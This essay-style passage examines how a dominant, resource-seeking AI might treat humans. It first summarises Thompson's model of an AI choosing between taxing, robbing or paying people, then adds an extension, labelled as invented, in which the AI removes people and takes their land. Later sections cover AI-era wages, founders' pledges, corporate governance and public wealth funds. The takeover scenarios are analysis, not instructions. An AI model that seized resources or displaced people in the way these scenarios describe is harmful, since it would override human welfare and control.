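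## Whether a dominant AI would keep humans as a tax base

An AI system that ruled for its own purposes might need no human supporters. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that it could still have Olson's reason to leave people enough to work with. The paper first appeared in 2025, and that November a Marginal Revolution post, *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), recommended it as a rare serious model of AI catastrophe, though not as the final word.

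Thompson grants most of what pessimists about AI assume. His AI is far more capable than people, gives no weight to their welfare and wants all the resources it can get. The last assumption comes from AI safety researchers, who argue that systems with very different goals may all seek resources because resources help with almost any goal. In his main example, the AI wants to make paperclips, but people own the zinc it needs. Thompson then removes people's defences from the example one at a time.

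### Punishment and escape

In the mildest case, people can still punish the AI, perhaps by fining it or cutting off its electricity. The AI will steal zinc rather than pay for it unless it expects to be punished. People will punish it only if they would lose less by doing so than by accepting the theft. If the stolen zinc is worth 10 to them, they will punish the AI if doing so loses them 4, but not if it loses them 15. Thompson compares the second case to the crimes that societies tolerate because preventing all of them would cost too much. People might do better than his model implies if they deal with the AI repeatedly, since punishing one theft at a loss could deter the next ten.

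Thompson next makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. People can move to a rival that takes less, and they keep some of their ability to produce zinc when they move. An AI that steals everything gains once and afterwards has only what is left. A patient AI takes little enough that people prefer to stay.

This protection depends on a rival AI that takes less from humans. Thompson's only suggestions for why one would are that it might have less use for zinc or be more benevolent. The AIs in his scenario also never fight, because each is secure in its own territory. Konrad and Skaperdas noted that human rulers more often fought over farmers than competed to attract them.

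### When a monopolist prefers taxes

If the AIs collude, or one of them defeats the rest, people have nowhere else to go. Thompson applies Olson's argument directly to this case. The AI can steal everything and get S in the first period, but people then have little reason to produce, so it gets only s in each later period. Or it can collect a regular tax, T, that leaves people enough to make production worthwhile.

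The choice depends on its discount factor, δ. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values 10 units in the next period as much as 9 units now. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ) to it, and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). It does at least as well by taxing if

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the threshold is 60/90, or about 0.67. An AI with a δ of 0.95 would value taxing at 800 and stealing at 290. With a δ of 0.5, it would value taxing at 80 and stealing at 110, so it would steal.

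If a period is a year, this condition is easy to meet, because the AI only has to value next year's zinc at two-thirds of this year's. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan and people can make backups of it. But human rulers plundered when they expected to lose power, however long they might have lived. If an AI with a δ of 0.95 also faced a 30 per cent chance of losing its territory in each period, its effective discount factor would be 0.665, just below two-thirds, and it would do better to steal. An AI that expected a newer model to replace it soon would have the same incentive.

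Some safety researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, because such systems should have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since his model implies that a powerful but short-sighted AI may plunder. But the proposal is meant to stop an AI from seeking power in the first place, so his warning matters only if the AI becomes powerful anyway.

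He also suggests that a patient AI might limit itself, for example with a fixed tax schedule, so that people would invest more. As with an autocrat, nobody could hold it to that promise. People who paid the tax would not necessarily live well either. Thompson says that an AI that enslaved people would follow the same logic, providing food, health care and education only as far as they increased what it could extract. Stalin rationed food in a similar way.

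### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. Taxing no longer makes sense, because the AI can't collect again later. People know it will steal any surplus, so they produce only what they need themselves.

The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has produced. It can ignore people and use its time elsewhere, or it can pay them in advance and collect the zinc later. Suppose buying the zinc would be worth 50 to it on delivery and ignoring people would be worth 30 now. It will pay in advance if a unit of value on delivery is worth at least 0.6 to it today. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

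People wouldn't need to organise a strike for this to work, because each of them has a private reason not to produce what the AI will take. Thompson describes the case as worse for people than living under a monopolist. Yet in his model, people who are paid in advance do as well as those who can punish the AI, and better than those who pay tax, because the AI can't force them to work. An AI strong enough to take anything it liked could probably also force people to work.

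Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is too impatient to wait. This conclusion holds only if people's work remains worth taxing.

### Comparative advantage

Thompson defends that premise in a footnote. An AI might be better than people at producing zinc but have a larger advantage in designing nanomachines, so it would gain by leaving zinc production to people. Economists call this comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in work that requires it to give up less of other things than its trading partner would.

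The online post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example of trade between a person and an AI. The person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI uses 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a video, so it is far more efficient at both. But a video takes the AI as much energy as four hamburgers, while it takes the person only as much as one. If the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers, he gets two hamburgers for the energy he would have used to make one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

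Gains from trade are large. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. On the simplest model, trade with machines would raise people's wages in the same way, though according to the essay, scarce resources could still push wages to zero.

The theory of comparative advantage can show who should do which task, and that trade leaves a person no worse off than he would be on his own, but not that he can live on the pay. If he can make one video a day and needs three hamburgers a day to live, selling the video for two hamburgers benefits both sides, but he still starves. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes this point with a present-day example. Comparative advantage applies to everyone in Africa, but about a fifth of people there are undernourished.

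Even a person living on his own gets his energy from food, which takes land and sunlight to grow. If the AI could have the 10,000 joules he uses to make one video, it could make 500. He could never afford the price the AI would be willing to pay for that energy. If he owned it, he would do better to sell it and stop working.

Owning it would help him only if the AI respected his ownership. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) points out that David Ricardo, who developed the theory in the nineteenth century, assumed that trading partners could refuse to trade and would then be left alone. A conqueror can take people's land, force them to work, or both.

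Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers have fallen by about 40 per cent worldwide since 1890 and by 90 per cent in Europe. The economist Noah Smith explains in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion) that horses needed stables on city land and people to look after them. Once motor vehicles arrived, owners had more profitable uses for the land and labour.

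### Wages when computers can do every job

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what people would earn in a competitive economy where computers could do all valuable work. A worker's wage would equal the value of the computing needed to do the same work. If it took two units of computing to replace a nurse for an hour, and each unit could otherwise produce goods worth $15, the nurse would earn about $30 an hour. Wages would approach this level as computing capacity grew, and then stop rising.

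Output, however, keeps growing along with computing capacity, so the labour share approaches zero. Restrepo derives an upper limit on that share by counting people's work as part of the economy's computing capacity. If their work is equivalent to 1 unit of computing, wages can make up at most half of income when machines supply 1 unit, and at most 1 per cent when machines supply 99. The hosts of the podcast Empiricrafting doubted that such a long-run result is very informative about the next hundred years, though one of them thought a large fall in the share was very likely.

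Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage wouldn't reserve essential work for people. If only people grew food while machines did everything else, the food supply would limit the whole economy. It would then make sense to use machines for farming too, even if they were relatively better at something else.

He proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before such AI existed. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But he notes that the proof fails if production also depends on other limited resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He isn't very worried by this, since AI could increase the supply of land and energy. People also own land, so higher rents could make up for lower wages. Under Thompson's monopolist, though, nobody's property is secure, and the AI could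 take the rents too.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, takes limited resources more seriously. In his model, output doubles if workers, capital and land all double. AI can multiply the number of workers, since AIs count as workers, and can help build more capital, but it can't make more land. If landowners receive a tenth of all income, a thousandfold increase in workers and capital would halve wages unless technology improved.

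Technology would probably improve, so Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years before they fell. In January 2025 he guessed that wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below what a worker needed to survive, because hunger reduced the number of workers. If AI could do the same jobs, wages could fall as low as the cost of running it. People might still live well on other income, such as dividends or welfare. Korinek (2021) likewise expects that in the long run the gains will go to whoever owns land and energy.

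### When the land is worth more than the tax

In Thompson's model, the AI chooses between taxing people and robbing them. The model leaves out what else the AI could do with the land, water and energy they use. Crops store roughly 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on a field, while solar panels turn about a fifth of it into electricity. An AI could let people farm the field and tax their work, or cover the field with panels to run its own machines.

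Adding this choice to the model changes the result. The extension that follows is invented and does not come from Thompson. Suppose that the AI steals everything in the first period, as before, but then removes the people and uses their land and energy itself. If this brings in V in each later period, the whole plan is worth

S + δV / (1 − δ)

The table uses the earlier numbers and sets V at 50.

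| Discount factor | Tax people | Steal, and leave people on the land | Steal, and replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80 | 110 | 150 |
| 0.67 | 120 | 120 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 290 | 1,050 |

If V is greater than T, replacing people beats taxing them at every discount factor, because the AI gets more in every period. Patience, which would protect people from plunder, gives the AI more reason to replace them, as the advantage of replacement grows from 70 in the top row to 250 in the bottom one. If V is below T, patience can still protect people, but the AI may have to be more patient. With V at 30, the threshold discount factor rises from 0.67 to 0.86.

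Escape would no longer protect people either. An AI that could earn 50 from the land without people but only 40 from the people living on it would gain if they left, and rivals in the same position would turn them away.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might harm them in other ways, such as by polluting, and that they could pay it to stop. That could work for pollution that is cheap to avoid. But to keep their land, people would have to offer the AI at least V, which they can't afford if T is the most they can keep paying.

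*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues that such a powerful AI would not leave people the land they use just because it could easily do without it. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune was $77, but he won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. The analogy supports only the narrow point that wealth alone gives nobody a reason to share. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could easily spend the $77 if he wanted to.

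### What could make replacement unprofitable

The extension assumes that machines can do whatever people did for the AI. A comment on the forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* similarly argues that if AI could substitute perfectly for people and needed fewer resources, it would make sense to use people's resources to run more AI. Another commenter replied that perfect substitution is a very big "if", because being better at narrowly defined jobs isn't enough. An AI that still needed people to repair its power stations would lose far more than their taxes if it removed them.

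Smith thinks that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, as long as something that people don't use limited the amount of AI. His main candidate is computing power. In his example, the same computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth only $200, but it still makes sense to use the computing power for engineering and have the doctor see the patient. An AI short of chips would also have little use for more land, so V would be low.

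Computing capacity keeps growing, but Smith argues that comparative advantage would still matter however much there was. A richer economy would find more valuable uses for computing, so using it to replace a doctor would always mean giving up something else. Restrepo's model partly supports this. In the model, wages don't vanish because the value of a unit of computing settles at a positive level, but that value doesn't rise forever as Smith expects.

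A more serious difficulty is that chips need electricity and land. The more chips an AI has, the more it can do with the land and energy that people use, so V rises. Smith himself says the real economic danger is AI taking these resources. He wants governments to limit what data centres can use, but no government could enforce such a limit under a dominant AI.

Some work might keep its value because people want other people to do it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects workers to move into a "relational sector", where customers pay partly for a human being's involvement. This could employ many people while human customers had money to spend. It would be much less useful to an AI that wanted zinc. The AI could tax what people paid each other for haircuts and concerts, but that money would buy only haircuts and concerts. The sector would raise T only if it led people to produce more of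 what the AI could use.

Resistance could protect people for a time. Thompson notes that stealing uses up energy, computing and attention that an AI could put to better use, and removing billions of people would presumably use far more. If it used up 300 in the example, an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would go on taxing, because replacement would then be worth 750 and taxing 800. But an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would still choose replacement, which would be worth 4,750 after subtracting the 300, compared with 4,000 for taxing. A one-time loss matters less to a ruler who expects to benefit for longer. People would be safer if they could keep damaging the AI's machines every year, because that would lower V.

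An AI might also avoid a war by replacing people gradually. It could take the most useful land first and leave people the rest, or raise its charges for land and electricity until people could afford fewer children. Smith mentions a famine in India in the late 1800s that killed millions. Using farmland to grow cash crops for rich buyers far away probably made the famine worse, and those buyers didn't have to fight the people who went hungry.

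## Goodwill, ownership and law as substitutes for need

An owner of machines who gains nothing from people's work and has no reason to fear them may still not want them to starve. Olson deliberately left out this goodwill to find out how much order greed alone could produce. Goodwill matters far more once greed gives a ruler no reason to provide. How strong it has to be depends on how much providing would cost.

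### What it would cost to support everyone

If a decent living costs $15,000 a year, supporting 8 billion people would cost $120 trillion a year, roughly everything the world produced in 2026. If machines multiplied output by ten and a decent living still cost $15,000, the bill would fall to a tenth of output. Output would take 78 years to grow that much at 3 per cent a year, and about nine years at 30 per cent.

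The shakiest assumption is that living costs would stay the same. Food and housing take land and energy, which machines also use. In the last column of the table, land and energy make up $5,000 of the $15,000, and their price rises as fast as output.

| World output | Share needed if living costs don't change | Share needed if land and energy prices rise with output |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2026 | 100% | 100% |
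| Ten times as large | 10% | 40% |
| A hundred times as large | 1% | 34% |

If land and energy prices rise, providing for people always costs at least a third of output, however rich the world becomes. Landowners would gain from the higher prices, but many people own no land.

Foreign aid is a rough guide to how much people give to strangers whose work they can do without. Rich countries gave about a third of 1 per cent of their national income in 1970 and about the same share in 2024, although their income per person had more than doubled. In an economy a hundred times as large, that share would come to $5,000 a year for everyone in the world, which would pay for a third of a decent living if living costs hadn't changed. Some aid also serves the donor's foreign policy, so goodwill alone might provide less.

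Generous owners could also lose ground to less generous ones. Suppose two companies each own half of the world's machines, earn 20 per cent a year on them and reinvest whatever they don't give away. If one gives away a tenth of its income and the other gives nothing, the generous company's share of the machines falls from 50 to 38 per cent in 30 years and to 16 per cent in a century. If it gives away only a hundredth, it still has 49 per cent after 30 years and 46 per cent after a century. Generous owners therefore lose much less ground as support becomes cheaper. The example is unfavourable to the generous company because it assumes that its rival never spends anything on itself. Spending on palaces would slow the rival's growth as much as spending the same amount on feeding people.

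Even if the money came, the people living on it would have no say in it. An owner could cut off anyone who criticised him, or pay only those who agreed to move off valuable land, and they would have nothing to withhold from him. They would be less safe than the cattle in Olson's comparison, because the rancher loses money if his cattle die.

### The benevolence of the butcher

Adam Smith wrote that we expect our dinner from the butcher's regard for his own interest, not from his benevolence. An online essay, *The benevolence of the butcher*, applies the remark to AI. It describes a world in which about 10,000 people own all the machines, trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had proposed a tax on capital that would pay every American an income. The essay argues that this income would depend on the owners' benevolence, since everyone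 else could no longer win anything by striking or rebelling.

The author argues that giving everyone shares in the AI companies wouldn't solve this, because "shares are just pieces of paper" if a handful of people control the AI itself. The author instead proposes giving everyone a piece of the cryptographic key needed to command the AI, so that a large group could block an order. The author doesn't know how to design such a system, but thinks it should give real power to thousands or millions of people acting together without letting any one person freeze the country.

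A commenter replied that provision depends little on benevolence. States collect taxes by threatening force, and in a democracy voters control the state. If the state owned the machines, it wouldn't even need the threat. The commenter added that a factory owner's wealth is also mostly legal title. He keeps the factory only because the police and the courts will take his side, so he depends on other people as much as anyone does. AI might even strengthen formal power, because people could build machines that follow the law more reliably than officials do.

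The author answered that legal documents hold today because the people who uphold them need one another. Feudal kings kept their thrones while their lords found them useful. Once industry and firearms changed the basis of power, most kings lost their thrones or became figureheads. The author expects owners to get their way mostly by lobbying, without needing violence. An owner who makes steel would rather trade it for other owners' goods than pay a tax to support people who have nothing to offer him, and politicians would need his steel more than they needed voters. Another commenter worried more about politicians than owners, because plotters now have to recruit many people, any of whom might talk, whereas an automated army would not report a plot.

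The reply seems right about Altman's tax, since a tax that the police can enforce isn't charity. But its argument depends on voters controlling the police, even after machines have replaced the officers. The commenter largely accepts this, and says that societies would have to write down and rebuild the checks that now exist because so many people have to cooperate. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether people would succeed in doing that.

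### What AI founders have pledged

Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said the promise is a response to the danger of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Sataua, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, 2026). The pledged shares were worth $112 billion when the company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. But the company's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much or to whom, and nobody could sue them for changing their minds.

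The company has also put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the same price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions "direct distributions to specific populations" as one possible use of the fund and harm to workers from AI as an example of a problem it could address. But the company owns the fund outright and had announced no timetable for paying anything out. Together, the fund and the founders' pledges would have been enough for a single payment of about $23 to each person in the world. They could support large numbers of people only if the company earned a sizeable part of the world's income.

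By then it would matter a great deal who controlled the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. The founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters and no right to profits. A founder who gave away 98 per cent of his or her stock would still have a say in how to vote that share. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), this control ends only after the number of founders in the arrangement has stayed below three for 90 days. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

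Olson expected rulers to behave well when they had a large stake in what they ruled. Anthropic's structure deliberately separates control from that stake. Trustees who earn nothing from the company's profits have less reason to chase them at the public's expense, but under his theory they also have no reason to do anything else well, so much depends on their convictions. The company has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Under Delaware law, though, only stockholders can sue over that balance, so a translator who lost her job to Claude could not.

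State attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's promises from outside, because they supervise charities and a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had won concessions to ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose. At the end of 2025 the foundation's interests in the company were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year, or about 0.025 per cent of that sum. The comparison is rather unfair, because the restructuring had taken place only in October and shares in a private company are hard to sell.

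The foundation is also less separate from the company than the arrangement suggests. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose comment on an earlier post had prompted the butcher essay. He joined in September 2026, about six weeks before California's deadline for appointing another independent director. Bonta's office can stop the foundation from spending its money on private luxuries. It would find it much harder to force the foundation to feed people, because the foundation's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and grants for medical research fit that description too.

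### Citizens who own machines and can vote

People who own the machines don't need anyone's generosity. In McGuire and Olson's model, a ruling majority restrains itself because its members earn market income, and if they earn enough, they stop exploiting outsiders altogether. The argument doesn't require this income to be wages, so citizens who lived on dividends and still controlled the government would have an encompassing interest without working.

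The example territory shows how much this could matter. Suppose the same formula describes an economy in which machines do all the work and a majority of citizens can set the taxes.

| Share of the machines that voters own | Tax rate they choose | Voters' income | Other owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100 | 200 |
| A fifth | 37.5% | 156 | 312 |
| A third | 25% | 225 | 450 |

Voters who own nothing tax the machines' owners as heavily as an autocrat taxes his farmers. If the owners gave them a third of the machines, voters would halve the tax and spend more on public goods, and the owners' income would rise from 200 to 450. A selfish owner could therefore gain from sharing ownership, provided voters really could tax him. The gain might be much smaller in a real economy, because its size comes from an invented formula in which taxes greatly discourage production.

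The owners would do better still, with 675, if they abolished the vote, kept all the machines and ruled alone. Citizens with shares but no vote might be safe for a while, because rulers who own two-thirds of the machines gain nothing by raising a flat tax. But those rulers could seize the citizens' shares, as an autocrat could seize the miller's mill, and gain 225 a year.

### Norway and Alaska

Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the American public to own half of the biggest AI companies, has pointed to Norway and Alaska, which already have public funds. Both built their funds from oil, but they pay people in different ways.

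Norway's government takes most of the profit from its oil by law, through a 78 per cent tax on oil companies' profits and its own stakes in the fields. Since 1996 it has put the money into a fund that invests only abroad. By the end of 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 per Norwegian. Parliament transfers money from the fund into the ordinary budget rather than paying it directly to citizens, and these transfers cover about a fifth to a quarter of public spending on things like hospitals and pensions.

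Since 2001 Norwegian governments have aimed to spend only the return they expect the country's oil fund to earn after inflation. They first estimated this at 4 per cent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. The guideline isn't a law, so any majority in parliament could drop it. The Progress Party campaigned for years to spend more of the oil money, yet its leader, Siv Jensen, was finance minister when the government lowered the figure.

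Norwegians already controlled their government when Phillips Petroleum found a giant oilfield off their coast in 1969. Cabinets had answered to parliament since 1884, and all men had been able to vote since 1898 and all women since 1913. Officials also had practice in bargaining over natural resources. Under laws from the early twentieth century, private companies could build power stations on Norway's waterfalls but had to hand them over to the state after a set period. The national pension scheme also came before the oil, in 1967. When the oil money arrived, voters could remove a government that wasted it, and no ruler could keep it for himself. Norway is therefore good evidence that people who already control a state can keep control of it when it becomes rich, but weak evidence that a public fund would make any other government serve its people.

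Alaska sold drilling rights for $900 million in 1969 and spent the money within a few years. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a permanent fund, whose principal the state may not spend. Since 1982 every resident, including children, has received an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. Jay Hammond, the governor who designed the dividend, wanted people to have a personal reason to protect the fund from politicians and lobbies.

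This worked for more than 30 years. In 1999 over 80 per cent of voters rejected using some of the fund's earnings to pay for public services. Then oil revenue collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for that year's dividend. State law set a formula for the dividend, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature and governor could decide the amount each year. The dividend now competes with schools and roads for the same money. It was $1,000 in 2025, the same as in 1982, when $1,000 bought more than three times as much.

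Alaskans still own a fund worth more than $80 billion, because the constitution protects the principal. Only an ordinary law protected the dividend, and politicians stopped following it when they needed the money. Even so, they had to argue about the cut in public and face voters afterwards. Walker's successor won office in 2018 by promising bigger dividends, though he mostly failed to deliver them.

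AI companies are a poor match for either precedent, as Cameron argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026). The oil lay under land or seabed that the state controlled, and it could not be moved to another country before it was extracted. An AI company belongs to its investors and can put its next data centre abroad. Norway also spreads its money over thousands of companies, while an AI fund would depend on a few. In one respect the Norwegian fund is already an AI fund, because it owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, including shares in large technology companies. But about half of its investments are in the United States, and Norwegians' votes would not protect those investments if an American government stopped respecting foreign shareholders.

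### Public shares and taxes on AI

Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). A seven-member commission would oversee the fund, the public would receive direct payments, and the government would get votes and seats on company boards. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The bill was still a proposal in August 2026.

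Sanders expects the fund to hold about $7 trillion. If it followed Norway's guideline and spent 3 per cent a year, each American would get about $620 annually, less than Alaska's dividend in 2025. Such a fund would be valuable for what it could pay later. If AI companies grew to twenty times their present value, the same shares would pay each American about $12,000 a year. If labour-replacing AI never arrived, people would have lost little by waiting for it.

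President Trump has discussed smaller public stakes with AI companies, and OpenAI could give the government 5 per cent of its shares, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Olson's theory makes that suspicion reasonable, because a government that owned half of an AI company would lose half of any profit that a safety rule cost the company, and so would hesitate to make the rule. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". Paying the returns directly to citizens might help, because each would lose only a few dollars from a rule that made them safer.

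A government could also leave firms in private hands and tax their profits. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the two approaches for an economy in which machines can do every essential task. A tax that funds an equal income for everyone can, in principle, leave people with the same incomes as public ownership would, but they expect public ownership to last better in practice. Owners who pay a tax have a reason to hide profits or move them abroad, and to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than the economy. Payments that never rise would shrink as a share of a growing economy even if no one voted to cut them. If they started at a fifth of output and output grew by 20 per cent a year, they would amount to about half of 1 per cent of output after 20 years.

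Universal basic capital avoids this by giving each person a right to a share of capital income, which grows as capital does. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these rights. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers that they could sell or exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money at once and sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry.

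What a government taxes also matters. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues recommend would be fairly easy to collect, because the cloud companies that run AI models could count the tokens and report what each model's owner owes. But Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become so plentiful that it earns a shrinking share of income, while nearly all income goes to the owners of the chips and robots it runs on. Revenue from a token tax would then fall relative to output, and a government would need to tax the chips and robots or own some of them.

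None of this would do much for a country that has no AI companies. Growiec and colleagues point out that its people receive nothing whether the profits go to foreigners or to an AI acting for itself, so the difference doesn't affect inequality within the country. They mention a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales in a country instead of its location. A government could enforce this by threatening to keep the company out of its market, but the threat would work only while the country's people still had money to spend.

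### Whether promises made now would hold later

Drago and Laine also want governments to prepare before people lose their economic value. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they suggest a public fund that must pay citizens a set percentage, or a constitutional duty on governments to meet basic needs. However, how well a constitutional right protects people depends on how it is enforced. South Africa's constitution guarantees access to housing, and in 2000 Irene Grootboom, who lived in a squatter settlement, won a case about it in the country's highest court. She died in 2008, still without a house. The judges were independent and the government accepted their ruling, but the ruling only required it to run a reasonable housing programme, not to give her a house.

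At the end of 2026, workers can still strike, governments still depend on their taxes, and companies still need them as customers. People can use that leverage to demand shares or constitutional rights, but they will need them most after the leverage has gone. Suppose the owners agree to pay citizens 60 a year because a general strike would cost them 100. Once machines can do the strikers' jobs, the owners would save 60 a year by stopping, and they will keep paying only if stopping would cost them more than that. Signing the agreement early gets people better terms but doesn't by itself ensure that the owners will keep to them.

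This is why Drago and Laine think that better institutions alone "won't be stable". They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, so that people stay useful longer and have time to acquire property and organise politically. In 2025 they thought this would leave people at least a few years. AI has since improved faster than the trend they relied on. They also propose banning AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, which would be much easier before any AI system had wealth to defend.

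The commenter in the butcher debate, however, argued that systems of power often survive after they stop reflecting how important people really are. They doubted that American democracy survives mainly because workers earn about 60 per cent of national income rather than zero. For example, the Gulf states kept welfare they first granted under threat, and retirees who do no paid work still receive pensions.

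British landowners are a useful test because they kept their formal power after their economic importance faded. In the early nineteenth century they dominated Parliament, and farming was a large part of the economy. By 1900 industry and trade were many times larger than farming, yet the House of Lords, full of landowners, could still block any law. The peers kept this veto after using it to stop Irish Home Rule in 1893, but lost it in 1911, within two years of using it against the 1909 budget, which taxed land. Most hereditary peers lost their seats in 1999. The landowners' power therefore outlasted its economic basis by decades, though they eventually lost it to people who had become more important than they were. A delay that long might give citizens enough time to adapt to AI, if change came at the same pace.

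Many of the same families stayed rich, though, and kept their land long after they lost political power. The industrialists and voters who replaced them owned property too, and a law that let the government seize a duke's fields would have put a mill owner's factory at risk. Citizens' shares in AI companies might be safe for the same reason, if the richest owners relied on the same courts and the same kind of share. But shares that people can't sell would have to be a separate kind, and a government could cancel those without touching anyone else's. Ordinary shares would be harder to single out, but poor people could sell them, as many Russians did with their vouchers.
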